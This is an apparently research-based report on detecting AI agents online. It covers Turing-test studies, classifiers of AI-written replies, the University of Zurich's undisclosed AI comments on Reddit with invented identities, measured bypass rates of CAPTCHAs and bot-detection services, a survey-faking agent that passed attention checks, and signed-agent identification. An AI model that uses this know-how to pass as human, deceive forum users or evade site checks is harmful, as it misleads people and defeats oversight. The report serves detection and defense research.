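*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether using Finnish, a less widely spoken language, would expose a model by making imitation harder, as the researchers expected. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The study subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of games, which gives a score of 0.03, where 0 is guessing. With so few games, the 95% range runs from about −0.30 to 0.35. At the upper end, judges who always gave an answer would be right about two-thirds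 of the time. The test gives no sign that Finnish helped the judges, but it can't rule out that they had some skill.

People can get better at spotting AI with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students played a group game in which they voted on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% with each round (e^0.190) and were about 51% higher on the second day (e^0.415). A student with a 40% chance of being right in one round would have about a 45% chance in the next. Some students asked questions to test whether a player had a body and knew what was going on around them. The students had the advantage of meeting the AI repeatedly, while forum users may never learn whether they guessed right.

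In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. Participants sometimes mistook models for people. A group conversation resembles a forum more than a private interview does, but everyone knew that some of the others were AI. Someone reading about bus times on a forum usually isn't trying to spot AI, so an agent might attract less suspicion there than in any of these tests.

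### Detecting AI-written replies on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced human judges with classifiers in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They asked nine open-weight models to reply to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics in the style of particular users. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The data covered 250 users on X, 492 on Reddit and 59 on Bluesky, with 20 replies each.

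For each model, the researchers trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on equal numbers of human and AI replies, then tested it on replies it hadn't seen. When the models had only a written description of the user to imitate, BERT's accuracy never fell below 85%. Further help could include examples of the user's own writing, relevant earlier posts and extra training. With the best combination of these, accuracy was mostly between 75% and 85% for the models that were hardest to detect. Optimizing the replies to fool a classifier lowered accuracy further, but never to 50%. The replies were easiest to detect on Bluesky and Reddit and hardest on X.

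These are retrained classifiers, so an ordinary website would probably do worse. Even the 75% puts TV at about 0.5 or more.

Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest on simpler measurements to find out what distinguished the models' replies from people's. One of the most useful measurements on all three platforms was a toxicity score, another model's estimate of how abusive a reply was, presumably because developers train most models to be polite. The number of hashtags and emojis mattered on X, while the number of words and their average length mattered on Bluesky and Reddit. Models and people also differed in how often they expressed affection, optimism and other emotions.

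Models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to detect than versions without that training. This fits the toxicity result, since the same stage of training usually makes a model more helpful and even-tempered. Size made little difference, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human-like overall than the 8-billion one.

Some of the gap in length may come from the experiment itself. The prompt asked for a one-sentence reply, while people on social media could write as much as they liked. Another important measurement, which the paper calls a proxy for perplexity, probably has the same problem. It is the entropy of the words in a reply:

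H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the fraction of the reply's words that are w. A reply of n words with no repeats has an entropy of log₂ n, so for short replies entropy largely measures word count.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. After the models had examples and context, average word length became the most useful measurement on all three platforms, and a one-sentence limit doesn't require longer words. Toxicity also remained useful, especially on X and Reddit. The results may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any Pagan and colleagues tested.

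### Why readers miss what a classifier finds

The two kinds of result are compatible, because a reply can be plausible for a person and still be more common among agents. Suppose 30% of agents' replies end with a friendly wish such as "Safe travels!", compared with 10% of people's. One such ending wouldn't be suspicious, since many people write them too. But given equal numbers of replies from people and agents, a rule that attributes replies with a wish to agents and all others to people would be right 60% of the time.

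A classifier can combine many clues of this size. With ten independent clues, each strong enough for 60% accuracy, the normal model used earlier gives an accuracy of Φ(0.25√10), or about 79%. Word length, punctuation and emotional tone aren't independent, so real text would need more than ten clues to reach that accuracy. A reader can't easily combine so many measurements and doesn't know how common each value is among people.

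Readers also rely on misleading clues. In the study Antipov describes, human judges labeled 64% of conversations between two people as human and 57% of conversations between two AI systems, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They also labeled as human 67% of the conversations between BlenderBot, an older chatbot, and another AI. Even simple classifiers beat people at most of the study's six tasks. In a task where participants named objects in pictures, the classifiers recognized 72% of machine answers, while human judges recognized 63%.

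*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people whole Reddit discussions, some real and some generated, and concluded that language models can produce realistic discussions among several users. It directly contrasts its use of human judges with the purely automated approach of Pagan and colleagues. An agent on a forum has to convince at least its readers, and whether it also has to get past a classifier depends on the site.

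Tone also seems to affect how well people spot bots. The security company Surfshark reported that 1,722 people spotted 50.2% of hostile bots but 38% of friendly ones, according to 김 (2026) in *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다”…탐지율 38% 불과*.

### Language models as judges

A website could also ask a language model to read its visitors' messages. *When machines judge humanness*, a 2026 paper from Paris Cité University, tested seven models as interrogators. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and included ChatGPT 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each test, one model asked an unknown participant up to ten questions, then decided whether the participant was human, gave a probability and explained its reasons. The participants were 20 members of the research group and the same seven models.

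News reports disagree about the main result. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the judges identified three AI participants in 98 tests, while *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports three in 238. The totals are consistent if each of the seven judges interviewed each of the 20 people (140 tests) and each of the seven models under two prompts (98 tests). The share of AI participants caught would then be 3 in 98, or about 3%, because the other 140 tests involved only people.

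Müller's percentages support this. The judges caught 3 of the 49 AI participants (6.1%) that had only a brief instruction to seem human and hide that they were AI, and none of those with detailed instructions.

The low figure partly reflects how ready the models were to say "human", since a judge that called everyone human would have caught no AI participants. On average, the judges rated other models more likely to be human than real people were, with probabilities of 88% and 78%. These averages don't show how many people the judges mistook for AI. If a judge said "AI" whenever the probability was below 50%, an average of 78% is compatible with misjudging anywhere from none to 44% of the people.

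The judges may have been looking for the wrong things. Of the 1,714 questions they asked, 14% were about feelings and 13% about memories. They most often justified their verdicts by how authentic a participant's personality seemed or how believable the emotions were. Language models are trained on many descriptions of feelings and can easily produce one. When the judges did identify an AI, the main clue was its unusually structured and uniform answers.

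The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. Other experiments with models of about the same age had similar results. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who hadn't taken part. Both the models and the people were less accurate than the original interrogators, and below chance overall. Jones also found that language models were significantly worse judges than people, but that people reading transcripts did about as well as people asking questions live. The two studies therefore differ on how much accuracy people lose when they only read a conversation, as forum readers usually do.

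AI judges are also unreliable with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models classified spoken dialogues with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for people. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models called most of the dialogues human, while another called most of them machine.

These results are consistent with the high accuracy of Pagan and colleagues' classifiers. BERT is much smaller than any of these judges, but it was trained on thousands of labeled examples from the model it had to recognize. The judges relied only on what they had already learned about how people and AI systems write.

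### Imitating a particular person

Passing as a specific person is harder than passing as just any person, because a specific person has friends who know them and old posts to compare against. *Who are you?* applies the Turing test to imitating specific people. It notes that most earlier work on personalized models checked whether the models' survey answers or choices in economic games matched the real person's. A model could match someone's opinions on taxes and still write nothing like them.

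Pagan and colleagues provide the closest measurements for social media, because their models imitated particular accounts. Giving the model a written description of the user, such as their interests and writing style, barely changed how detectable its replies were and sometimes made them easier to detect. Showing the model ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by a further 2 to 10. Extra training on the data had mixed effects.

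However, the classifier only had to tell human replies from AI ones, not judge whether a reply sounded like the user being imitated. A model that ignored the user and wrote like an average commenter could therefore have scored well. On Bluesky, each "user" was a cluster of similar accounts, so those results don't concern individuals.

Pagan and colleagues did compare each AI reply with what the user had actually written to the same post. They converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the cosine similarity:

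similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The replies that were hardest to detect were less similar to the user's own. The median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human trades off against saying what the person would have said.

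That trade-off may matter less for passing as a person than it seems. Someone who answered the same post on two different days might also make two quite different points, and the study has no such pairs for comparison. When readers don't know the account's owner, an agent only has to say something the owner could have said. The trade-off would matter more with a close friend, who might notice that the account had started defending a football team its owner hates.

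### Detecting short messages

Commercial detectors of AI text usually can't train on the specific agent they are trying to detect, and short messages give them little text to analyze. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa. The test texts covered many topics, lengths and AI models. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero. Its performance mostly held up on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text altered by software meant to hide its origin. The other detectors' results on such texts varied.

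Jabarian and Imas compare the detectors under what they call a policy cap, the highest rate of false positives (human text flagged as AI) that the user will tolerate. They set each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compare how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

That is far better than the accuracy of Pagan and colleagues' classifiers on one-sentence replies, even though those classifiers had been trained on text from the models they were tested on. But the texts differed in length. Fifty words is two or three sentences, while "14s running but like once an hour" is seven words. The models also differed, and Pagan and colleagues had tried to make theirs harder to detect. A near-zero error rate on typical AI writing therefore doesn't show that a detector would catch an agent that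 imitates forum slang.

The difference in false positives matters a great deal on a real forum. If agents write 5% of the replies, a detector with 75% recall and a 25% false positive rate, which corresponds to 75% accuracy, would be right about one time in seven when it flags a reply. With 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, it would be right about 91% of the time.

A weak detector would be more accurate if it judged an account by several replies. Under the normal model, 75% accuracy on one reply becomes about 98% on ten independent replies. If the scores of any two replies have a correlation of 0.1, accuracy on ten replies is about 94%. The correlation could easily be higher, because a person who writes formally does so in most of their posts. The detector would also repeatedly misclassify such a person as an AI.

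Detecting AI text also doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent posted it, since people paste in text from chatbots too, some because English is their second language.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-known field evidence comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months without telling users. Some comments claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another language model had first used the original poster's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

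The researchers measured persuasion using "deltas", which users of this forum award to comments that have changed their view. Their draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

Moderators, Reddit and many academics condemned the experiment. Nobody had agreed to take part, the comments broke the forum's rules on AI, and the researchers had used people's posting histories to influence them on sensitive subjects. The researchers had also falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent. Reddit banned the accounts, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

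According to the draft, no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a Turing test, because no one asked the users whether they thought so. Some may have suspected AI and said nothing, and the forum's rules tell users not to accuse one another of using it. A user could also award a delta for a convincing argument while doubting that a person wrote it. Because no one asked users about human comments either, there is no false positive rate, and the experiment can't show how well anyone could have told AI comments from human ones.

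It does show that AI comments could persuade people on a busy forum for months without causing an open dispute about who wrote them. But the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, so the agents weren't acting on their own. Reddit's chief lawyer also said the company had detected many of the accounts, even if readers hadn't.

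## How existing detection services perform against agents

Reddit can search for fake users with its own staff and years of account records. Most websites depend on another company's detection service, and many have no working protection. DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all ten got into 65.3% of the sites. DataDome sells bot protection, so it gains from making websites look unprotected. On a site without checks, an agent can pass without imitating human behavior.

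Sites that do check visitors mostly use detection services that differ from the laboratory classifiers described so far. Those classifiers were trained on examples of the agents they had to detect, and misclassifying a human visitor had no consequences for the researchers.

### Cloudflare's free tools

Wang and colleagues compared FP-Agent, their classifier trained on typing, pointing, scrolling and browser data, with two bot controls on Cloudflare's free plan. AI Crawl Control lets a site's owner write rules against particular AI crawlers, search bots and assistants, while Block AI Bots is a single switch against all AI crawlers. The researchers turned on both controls on their test website and sent all seven agents to do the usual tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks.

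Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests linked to Claude for Chrome and Comet, but these came from the vendors' servers, not from the browser doing the task. A site owner reading the log would therefore see that Cloudflare had blocked an Anthropic bot, even though Claude completed its task during that visit.

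One in seven is a poor result, but it is weak evidence of how well Cloudflare can detect agents from their behavior. The two controls target known AI bots, and Wang and colleagues didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. Precursor, which does record typing and pointer movement, came out after the test. FP-Agent also had a large advantage because it had been trained on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents. A fairer comparison would test both on an agent new to them.

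Fortune (2026) overstates how general the weakness is when it writes that bot detection can only measure traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature. A behavioral detector needs neither, though the description does fit what happened to Manus and the other six.

### Which defenses stopped which visitors

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defenses in January and February 2026. They put each one on its own website and sent six agents to visit, along with scripted bots and simple programs that download pages without a browser. To succeed, a visitor had to load the page and submit a short form that included a code shown there. Some agents ran with more than one language model or in a "stealth" mode, for a total of 16 agent set-ups.

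| Defense | How it works | Browser scripts let through (of 3) | Agent set-ups let through (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 3 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | Blocks software that gives a listed bot's name | 3 | 16 |
| Anubis | Makes the visitor's computer do a calculation | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | Checks the browser, sometimes adding a challenge | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | Challenges suspicious traffic and blocks listed AI bots | 3 | 13 |
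| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visitor in the background | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo | Presents a CAPTCHA | 0 | 4 |

The difference between agents and older bots is clearest in the Turnstile row. Turnstile stopped every browser script but only 2 of the 16 agent set-ups.

OpenClaw passed every defense with both models it ran on, and so did Claude for Chrome with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. They also got through two sites that combined several defenses. Of the 16 set-ups, 4 got through the combination of free and open-source defenses, which included Prosopo, and 10 got through the combination built on Cloudflare's services. Telling agents to try something else when they were blocked didn't improve overall results.

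A failure in these tests doesn't always mean that a service recognized an agent. ChatGPT Agent failed at Turnstile because the page stayed on its verification screen, though Turnstile never refused access. Skyvern ran out of time on Prosopo's CAPTCHA. Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 found the right place to click on that CAPTCHA but couldn't carry out the click. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to Opus being the less capable model, but Anthropic marketed it as the stronger of the two. A small difference in how each model handled one button seems at least as likely an explanation.

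Chance may also have affected the results. One version of Browser Use passed Turnstile and Cloudflare's other free tools on separate websites, but failed on the site that combined them. The published results give only a pass or a failure for each pairing, so they don't show how often a second attempt would have ended differently.

The visitor's IP address also affected the results. Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode let through cURL, a simple download program that includes its own name in each request. According to the researchers, Bot Fight Mode acts only on traffic from known data centers, and their requests came from a university. It might have blocked the same software on a rented server. These results are a weak test of behavioral detection, because a visit to one page with a three-field form gives a service few events to analyze.

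### Recognizing agents without blocking them

Fayolle and colleagues then trained their own classifier on data from these visits to identify each visit as coming from a particular tool or from a person. They left out the simple download programs, which don't run a page's scripts.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| IP address and network provider | 59.6% |
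| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Most mix-ups in the network data were between agents running on the researchers' own machines, which shared an address and often the same browser software. Cloud agents were easier to identify, and ChatGPT Agent's encrypted connection was enough to identify it every time.

The visits that the services had let through therefore contained enough evidence to recognize every agent. But the services have a harder task than the classifier, which only had to choose from a short list of known tools and whose human examples came from the researchers' own two computers. A commercial service has to handle unfamiliar software and millions of unusual human set-ups. Its customers may also want to let some agents in, for example to buy a train ticket.

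Disguising an agent often made it more likely to be blocked. reCAPTCHA v3 let through Crawl4AI and Browser Use with their ordinary settings but stopped all their versions designed to avoid detection. Some of these versions changed one browser property but not others that should match it, producing combinations that people's browsers rarely have. Browser Use's stealth mode also connected from IP addresses that Cloudflare and Google already distrusted. However, Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots stopped the ordinary Crawl4AI but not its two disguised versions.

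These disguises did little to make the agents' behavior look human. In a stress test that Nilforushan and colleagues published in November 2026, an agent built to look human got past detectors released by other researchers, but classifiers trained on its output still found differences from humans.

### Tests by companies that sell detection

The October 2026 Proof of Human benchmark ran 20 trials for each pairing of an agent and a service. hCaptcha caught between 0% and 16% of an agent's visits, depending on the agent. Turnstile caught none, and reCAPTCHA v3 caught between 72% and 100%. The benchmark's author sells a product that competes with all three.

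A service that catches none of 20 visits could still have a recall as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the reported percentages, such as 16% and 72%, are impossible with exactly 20 trials. The most likely explanation is that some trials failed for technical reasons and the author left them out. For example, 3 visits caught out of 19 is 16%, and 13 out of 18 is 72%.

The good score for reCAPTCHA v3 is hard to reconcile with other results. Fayolle and colleagues found that it let through 10 of 16 agent set-ups. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* used it as the example of a service that fails against agents in real browsers, after a test with OpenAI's Operator.

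Different score thresholds may explain much of the disagreement. reCAPTCHA v3 returns a score, and each website chooses the threshold below which it acts. The same service could catch nearly every agent at a strict threshold and miss most of them at a lenient one, but the strict threshold would also flag more people. A recall of 72% to 100% is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

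An earlier Roundtable comparison, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, used a larger sample. It tested five services, including Roundtable's own Proof of Human, with 150 automated sessions each. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Proof of Human the highest. Services that used both behavior and device data did better than Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which relied mainly on device and network data.

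Those percentages are recall across all 150 sessions, of which only 50 came from AI agents. The other 100 came from simple scripts and from tools that take over a person's browser. A service could score 33% by catching every script and missing every agent. To score 87%, Proof of Human had to catch at least 30 of the 50 agent sessions, even if it caught all 100 of the others, so its recall for agents could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Most of the tasks also involved typing, which is the kind of evidence Roundtable's product is designed to use.

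hCaptcha's measured detection rate depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Roundtable counted a session as caught whenever hCaptcha presented a challenge, unless the agent solved it. Many agents refused to try, and Roundtable didn't encourage them, though most could easily solve the challenges when they did try. Roundtable therefore calls its hCaptcha figure an upper bound. The figure would be much lower in a test where agents attempted every challenge, and this may partly explain the low October result.

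Resemble AI, which also sells software for detecting AI-generated media, reported the largest gap between detection tools. On October 29, 2026 it released RAD-S1, a model that classifies each session from pointer movement, click timing, scrolling, touch and typing rhythm, supported by browser data. The company says RAD-S1 recognized at least 98.8% of the disguised agents in its test, while the best of six common bot-detection tools caught 14.8% and the worst caught 3.1%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that Resemble AI named the six tools but gave no sample size, no list of agents and no rate at which RAD-S1 mistakes people for agents.

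The most important missing figure is how often RAD-S1 wrongly flags humans. A program that labeled every visitor an agent would catch more agents than RAD-S1's 98.8%, but it would also flag every human. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions are by agents and RAD-S1 catches 494 of them. About 98% of its flags would be correct if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9,500 human sessions, but only 51% would be correct if it wrongly flagged 5%, or 475 sessions. Resemble AI has published nothing that rules out either error rate.

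Without the list of agents, outsiders also can't tell whether RAD-S1 had been trained on them. If it had, the test compared a retrained classifier with six fixed detectors, and the earlier experiments suggest that the gap would be wide. The six tools' low scores are still plausible, because Wang and colleagues and Fayolle and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also observed ordinary agents getting past common services.

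### Puzzles

Some services still show a puzzle when their other checks are inconclusive. hCaptcha (2026) says its challenges remain highly effective against bots and agents, partly because they make attacks slower and more expensive. A puzzle can do this even if agents can solve it. The added expense matters to an attacker who needs a million accounts, but hardly to someone who sends an agent to book a single flight.

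Evidence on whether agents can solve puzzles is mixed. *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case from an Anthropic report on security incidents. A Claude model too powerful for general release had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, but it went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired.

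The refusals in Roundtable's benchmark show that whether a CAPTCHA stops an agent depends on the agent's willingness to solve it as well as its ability. Even an easy CAPTCHA will stop an agent whose developer has trained it not to solve them, but the same puzzle may not stop an agent without that training.

### Surveys filled in by agents

Survey companies pay people to fill in questionnaires, and some people now have an incentive to let an agent do it. The companies judge respondents by both their answers and their behavior. A common safeguard is the attention check, a question such as "Select 'strongly disagree' to show that you are reading". Companies also use logic puzzles, and they ask questions that a language model can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer is suspicious.

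Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent to test these safeguards and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (*PNAS*, 2025). The agent took on a persona with a given age, education and other traits, remembered its earlier answers and kept later ones consistent with them. It matched its written answers to the persona's education, and Westwood designed its timing, typing and pointer movement to look human. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

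The agent failed 12 of 6,000 checks, so a survey with ten such checks would catch it about 2% of the time. The checks could raise the share of agents in the data, because inattentive people fail them too. If 5% of respondents are agents and 10% of people fail a check, removing everyone who fails leaves a sample in which 5.5% are agents.

A few fake respondents can change which candidate leads in a close poll. A one-point lead among 1,500 people is 15 people, so 16 added answers for the opponent would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. He estimated that each fake response would cost about five cents.

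The 99.8% figure covers only the agent's answers. The results in earlier sections suggest that a classifier trained on recordings of the agent's typing and pointer movement would have found some signs of automation.

Ordinary agents were much less convincing in Xu and Malkin's survey, where pasted answers or missing keystrokes could reveal them. Westwood's agent did better because he built it to answer surveys convincingly. The open models that Rilla and colleagues tested fall in between, because their answer times were plausible even though nobody had designed them for surveys.

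Combining attention checks with a behavioral check catches more agents than attention checks alone. If an agent passes the attention checks 99.8% of the time but the behavioral check only 60% of the time, it passes both in about 60% of attempts. The combination also wrongly rejects more people. If the attention checks remove 3% of people and the behavioral check removes a different 2%, the survey loses 5%. Some behavioral rules would reject far more, such as a rule against copying and pasting, which would have rejected nearly a third of the human responses to the version of Xu and Malkin's survey that allowed it.

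Westwood's remedy has more to do with recruitment than detection. He argues that researchers should reconsider their reliance on online panels that almost anyone can join. They can instead invite people drawn from a list of addresses or registered voters, which limits how many times one operator can take part. This costs more, and an invited person can still hand the questionnaire to an agent. People may also be less frank about drug use or their health, since the researchers know whom they invited.

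### Wrongful blocking

Companies that sell bot detection rarely publish how often they mistake people for bots. DataDome does, and according to AIMultiple it reports a false positive rate of under 0.01%, meaning that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge. On a site with a million human visits a day, that could still mean almost 100 challenges a day. The figure is hard to check because a service usually learns that it has challenged a person when that person solves the puzzle, and someone who gives up looks much like a bot that failed.

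Many people fail CAPTCHAs. 爱范儿 cites a study from the 2023 USENIX Security conference that measured people's accuracy on common CAPTCHAs at 50% to 85%, while programs in earlier research had reached 85% to 100% on the same types. A person with a 50% chance of solving each puzzle will fail three in a row about one time in eight, compared with one time in 300 for a person with an 85% chance. Fayolle and colleagues warn that combining several challenges, which stopped most of the agents they tested, may make a site much harder for people to use.

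An average false positive rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 human visits are by people who use a screen reader, voice control or a switch, and that a detector wrongly flags half of these visits. If it flags 0.1% of the other visits, its overall false positive rate is only 0.6%, but about five in six of the visits it flags come from this group, which accounts for 1% of human visits. These people are likely to be flagged again whenever they return, because they use the same equipment.

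Small studies would probably miss this. If 1% of people use such equipment, a random sample of 56 has a 57% chance of including none of them. The chance is probably higher for a sample of undergraduates.

Better training data would help only up to a point, because dictation software and screen readers can produce much the same events as an agent. Without other evidence, a detector that accepts these events from people has to accept them from agents too. Browsers don't report screen reader use to websites, partly because that would reveal a disability to every site the person opens. A website could let people declare it themselves, but an agent could declare it too.

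Some people may also use a browsing agent because they find a website hard to operate. If the site blocks agents, correctly detecting theirs shuts them out just as mistaking a person for an agent would. No study described here counted such users, so the number affected is unknown.

How a site treats the visitors it flags matters as much as its error rate. Asking a wrongly flagged person to confirm a purchase by email does little harm, but a benefits office could do a great deal of harm by rejecting someone's application without telling them, particularly if it offers no telephone number.

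### Recording everyone to find a few

A behavioral detector has to record people to compare them with agents. If 5% of visitors are agents, 95% of the recordings are of people who did nothing to prompt the recording.

These recordings can reveal more than whether a visitor is human. Researchers use typing rhythm to recognize individuals and to look for signs of Parkinson's disease, and pointer movement can also help identify a person. Precursor leaves out which keys a visitor pressed, which removes the most obvious privacy risk. But the timing still reveals a little about the text, because some pairs of letters take longer to type than others, as the Aalto recordings show.

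Rijo reports that Resemble AI does all its scoring on its own servers, so the data leaves the visitor's browser. Besides behavioral measurements, the company's list of the data it collects includes the visitor's time zone, language and graphics hardware, the address and title of the page, and the page the visitor came from. If many websites used the same service and it kept the data, it could in principle connect one person's visits across them. A promise to delete recordings after scoring would reduce this risk, but visitors have no practical way to check that the promise is kept.

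People who try to limit such tracking can look suspicious. The home page of *Cap* (tiagozip, 2026), a free alternative to commercial CAPTCHAs, shows sample decisions. In one, a visitor whose browser extension blocks a common fingerprinting method gets a harder puzzle. Visitors using Brave and LibreWolf, two browsers that emphasize privacy, pass normally. These samples are a demonstration by the software's maker, so they don't show how often real people get harder puzzles for limiting tracking. Mozilla collects figures on the CAPTCHAs that Firefox users meet, and its *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* stresses that anyone quoting them needs to state the browsing mode and privacy settings.

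Proof-of-work avoids most of these problems. The visitor's computer does a calculation that takes little effort for one page but a lot of computing for a program that downloads millions, and this reveals almost nothing about the person to the site. Anubis, which works this way, needs no clicks or personal data, but it let through all 16 of the agent set-ups that Fayolle and colleagues tested.

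## Letting agents identify themselves and people prove they are human

A website could ask visitors for proof of what they are instead of judging them by their behavior. Browsers and bots already send a name with every request, in a line of text called the user-agent string, but the sender can put any name in it.

### False names and missing names

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The visits were a credential stuffing attack, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the case using data from Cequence, which sells bot protection.

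The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week. But one attacker can make hundreds of thousands of login attempts while a real agent might visit a shop once, so this doesn't mean that most visits under an agent's name are fake. TechIntelPro reports that PerplexityBot was the most impersonated AI bot in DataDome's figures, and nearly 2.4% of the requests in its name were fraudulent. It is also unclear how much the false name helped the attackers, since the fake agent's login attempts failed.

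Attackers also use the names of AI crawlers. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, describes a scanner that used 32 such names while searching websites for passwords and private keys. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million similar requests. Websites that let AI bots in by name give attackers a reason to use those names.

Cequence also found a real agent that used no agent name. In September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom company's websites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, read bills and added devices to shopping carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

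The telecom company's customers took about two weeks to switch to a new browser version, but the suspected agent traffic went from almost none to about 98% on that version in 48 hours, as would happen if one company updated all its cloud browsers together. This is good evidence that the traffic came from a single fleet, though only the launch date links that fleet to the particular agent. The telecom company let the traffic continue but monitored it.

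If the real agent had signed all its requests with a signature that attackers couldn't forge, the marketplace could have spotted the impostors. Signatures would have exposed the telecom company's visitors only if their vendor had chosen to sign or a law had required it.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a method for adding such signatures to web requests. The company behind an agent (its vendor) holds a private key that produces signatures and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make new ones. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

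Suppose an agent in a vendor's cloud has to look up concert tickets. Before the agent visits any site, the vendor publishes a public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain. This address identifies the agent, so the vendor can replace its keys without losing the agent's reputation. The draft doesn't require vendors to register with each website. Cloudflare, which checks signatures for its customers, also asks vendors to submit the address through a form and to sign the key file to show that they hold the private keys.

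The agent's software then signs each request. The signature must cover the website's name or the page's full address, the address of the key file, and the signature's creation and expiry times. It can also cover the page and the type of request, such as reading a page or submitting a form. The programmer Simon Willison found a request from ChatGPT's agent with a signature that covered all of these and was valid for one hour. The request's user-agent string named Chrome.

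When the request arrives, the ticket site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. A service such as Cloudflare can do this for the site. If anyone has changed a signed detail, the check fails.

The site also has to confirm that the key came from the address named in the request. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key at their own address, wait for the site to save it, and sign requests with it while naming OpenAI's address. OpenAI couldn't stop this by changing its own keys, because the site would never check them. Developers can also make smaller mistakes. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that built its own check for ChatGPT's signatures, warns them to leave the search terms out of a page's address when they reconstruct what the agent signed.

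The site can then admit, limit or block the agent by its key address, much as it would by an IP address. If a request has no signature, the site learns nothing about the visitor from that. Meunier and Major stress this because most web requests are unsigned.

### What a valid signature leaves unknown

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key for the named address signed the covered details. It doesn't show which user sent the agent or whether that user means well. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels the agent an "intermediary", meaning its users can control it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* points out that a site may trust OpenAI without trusting everyone who uses ChatGPT. Cloudflare is experimenting with ways to pass on information about the user. Vendors could instead give each user a separate key, but then every site the agent visited could recognize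 that user. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying keys to individuals.

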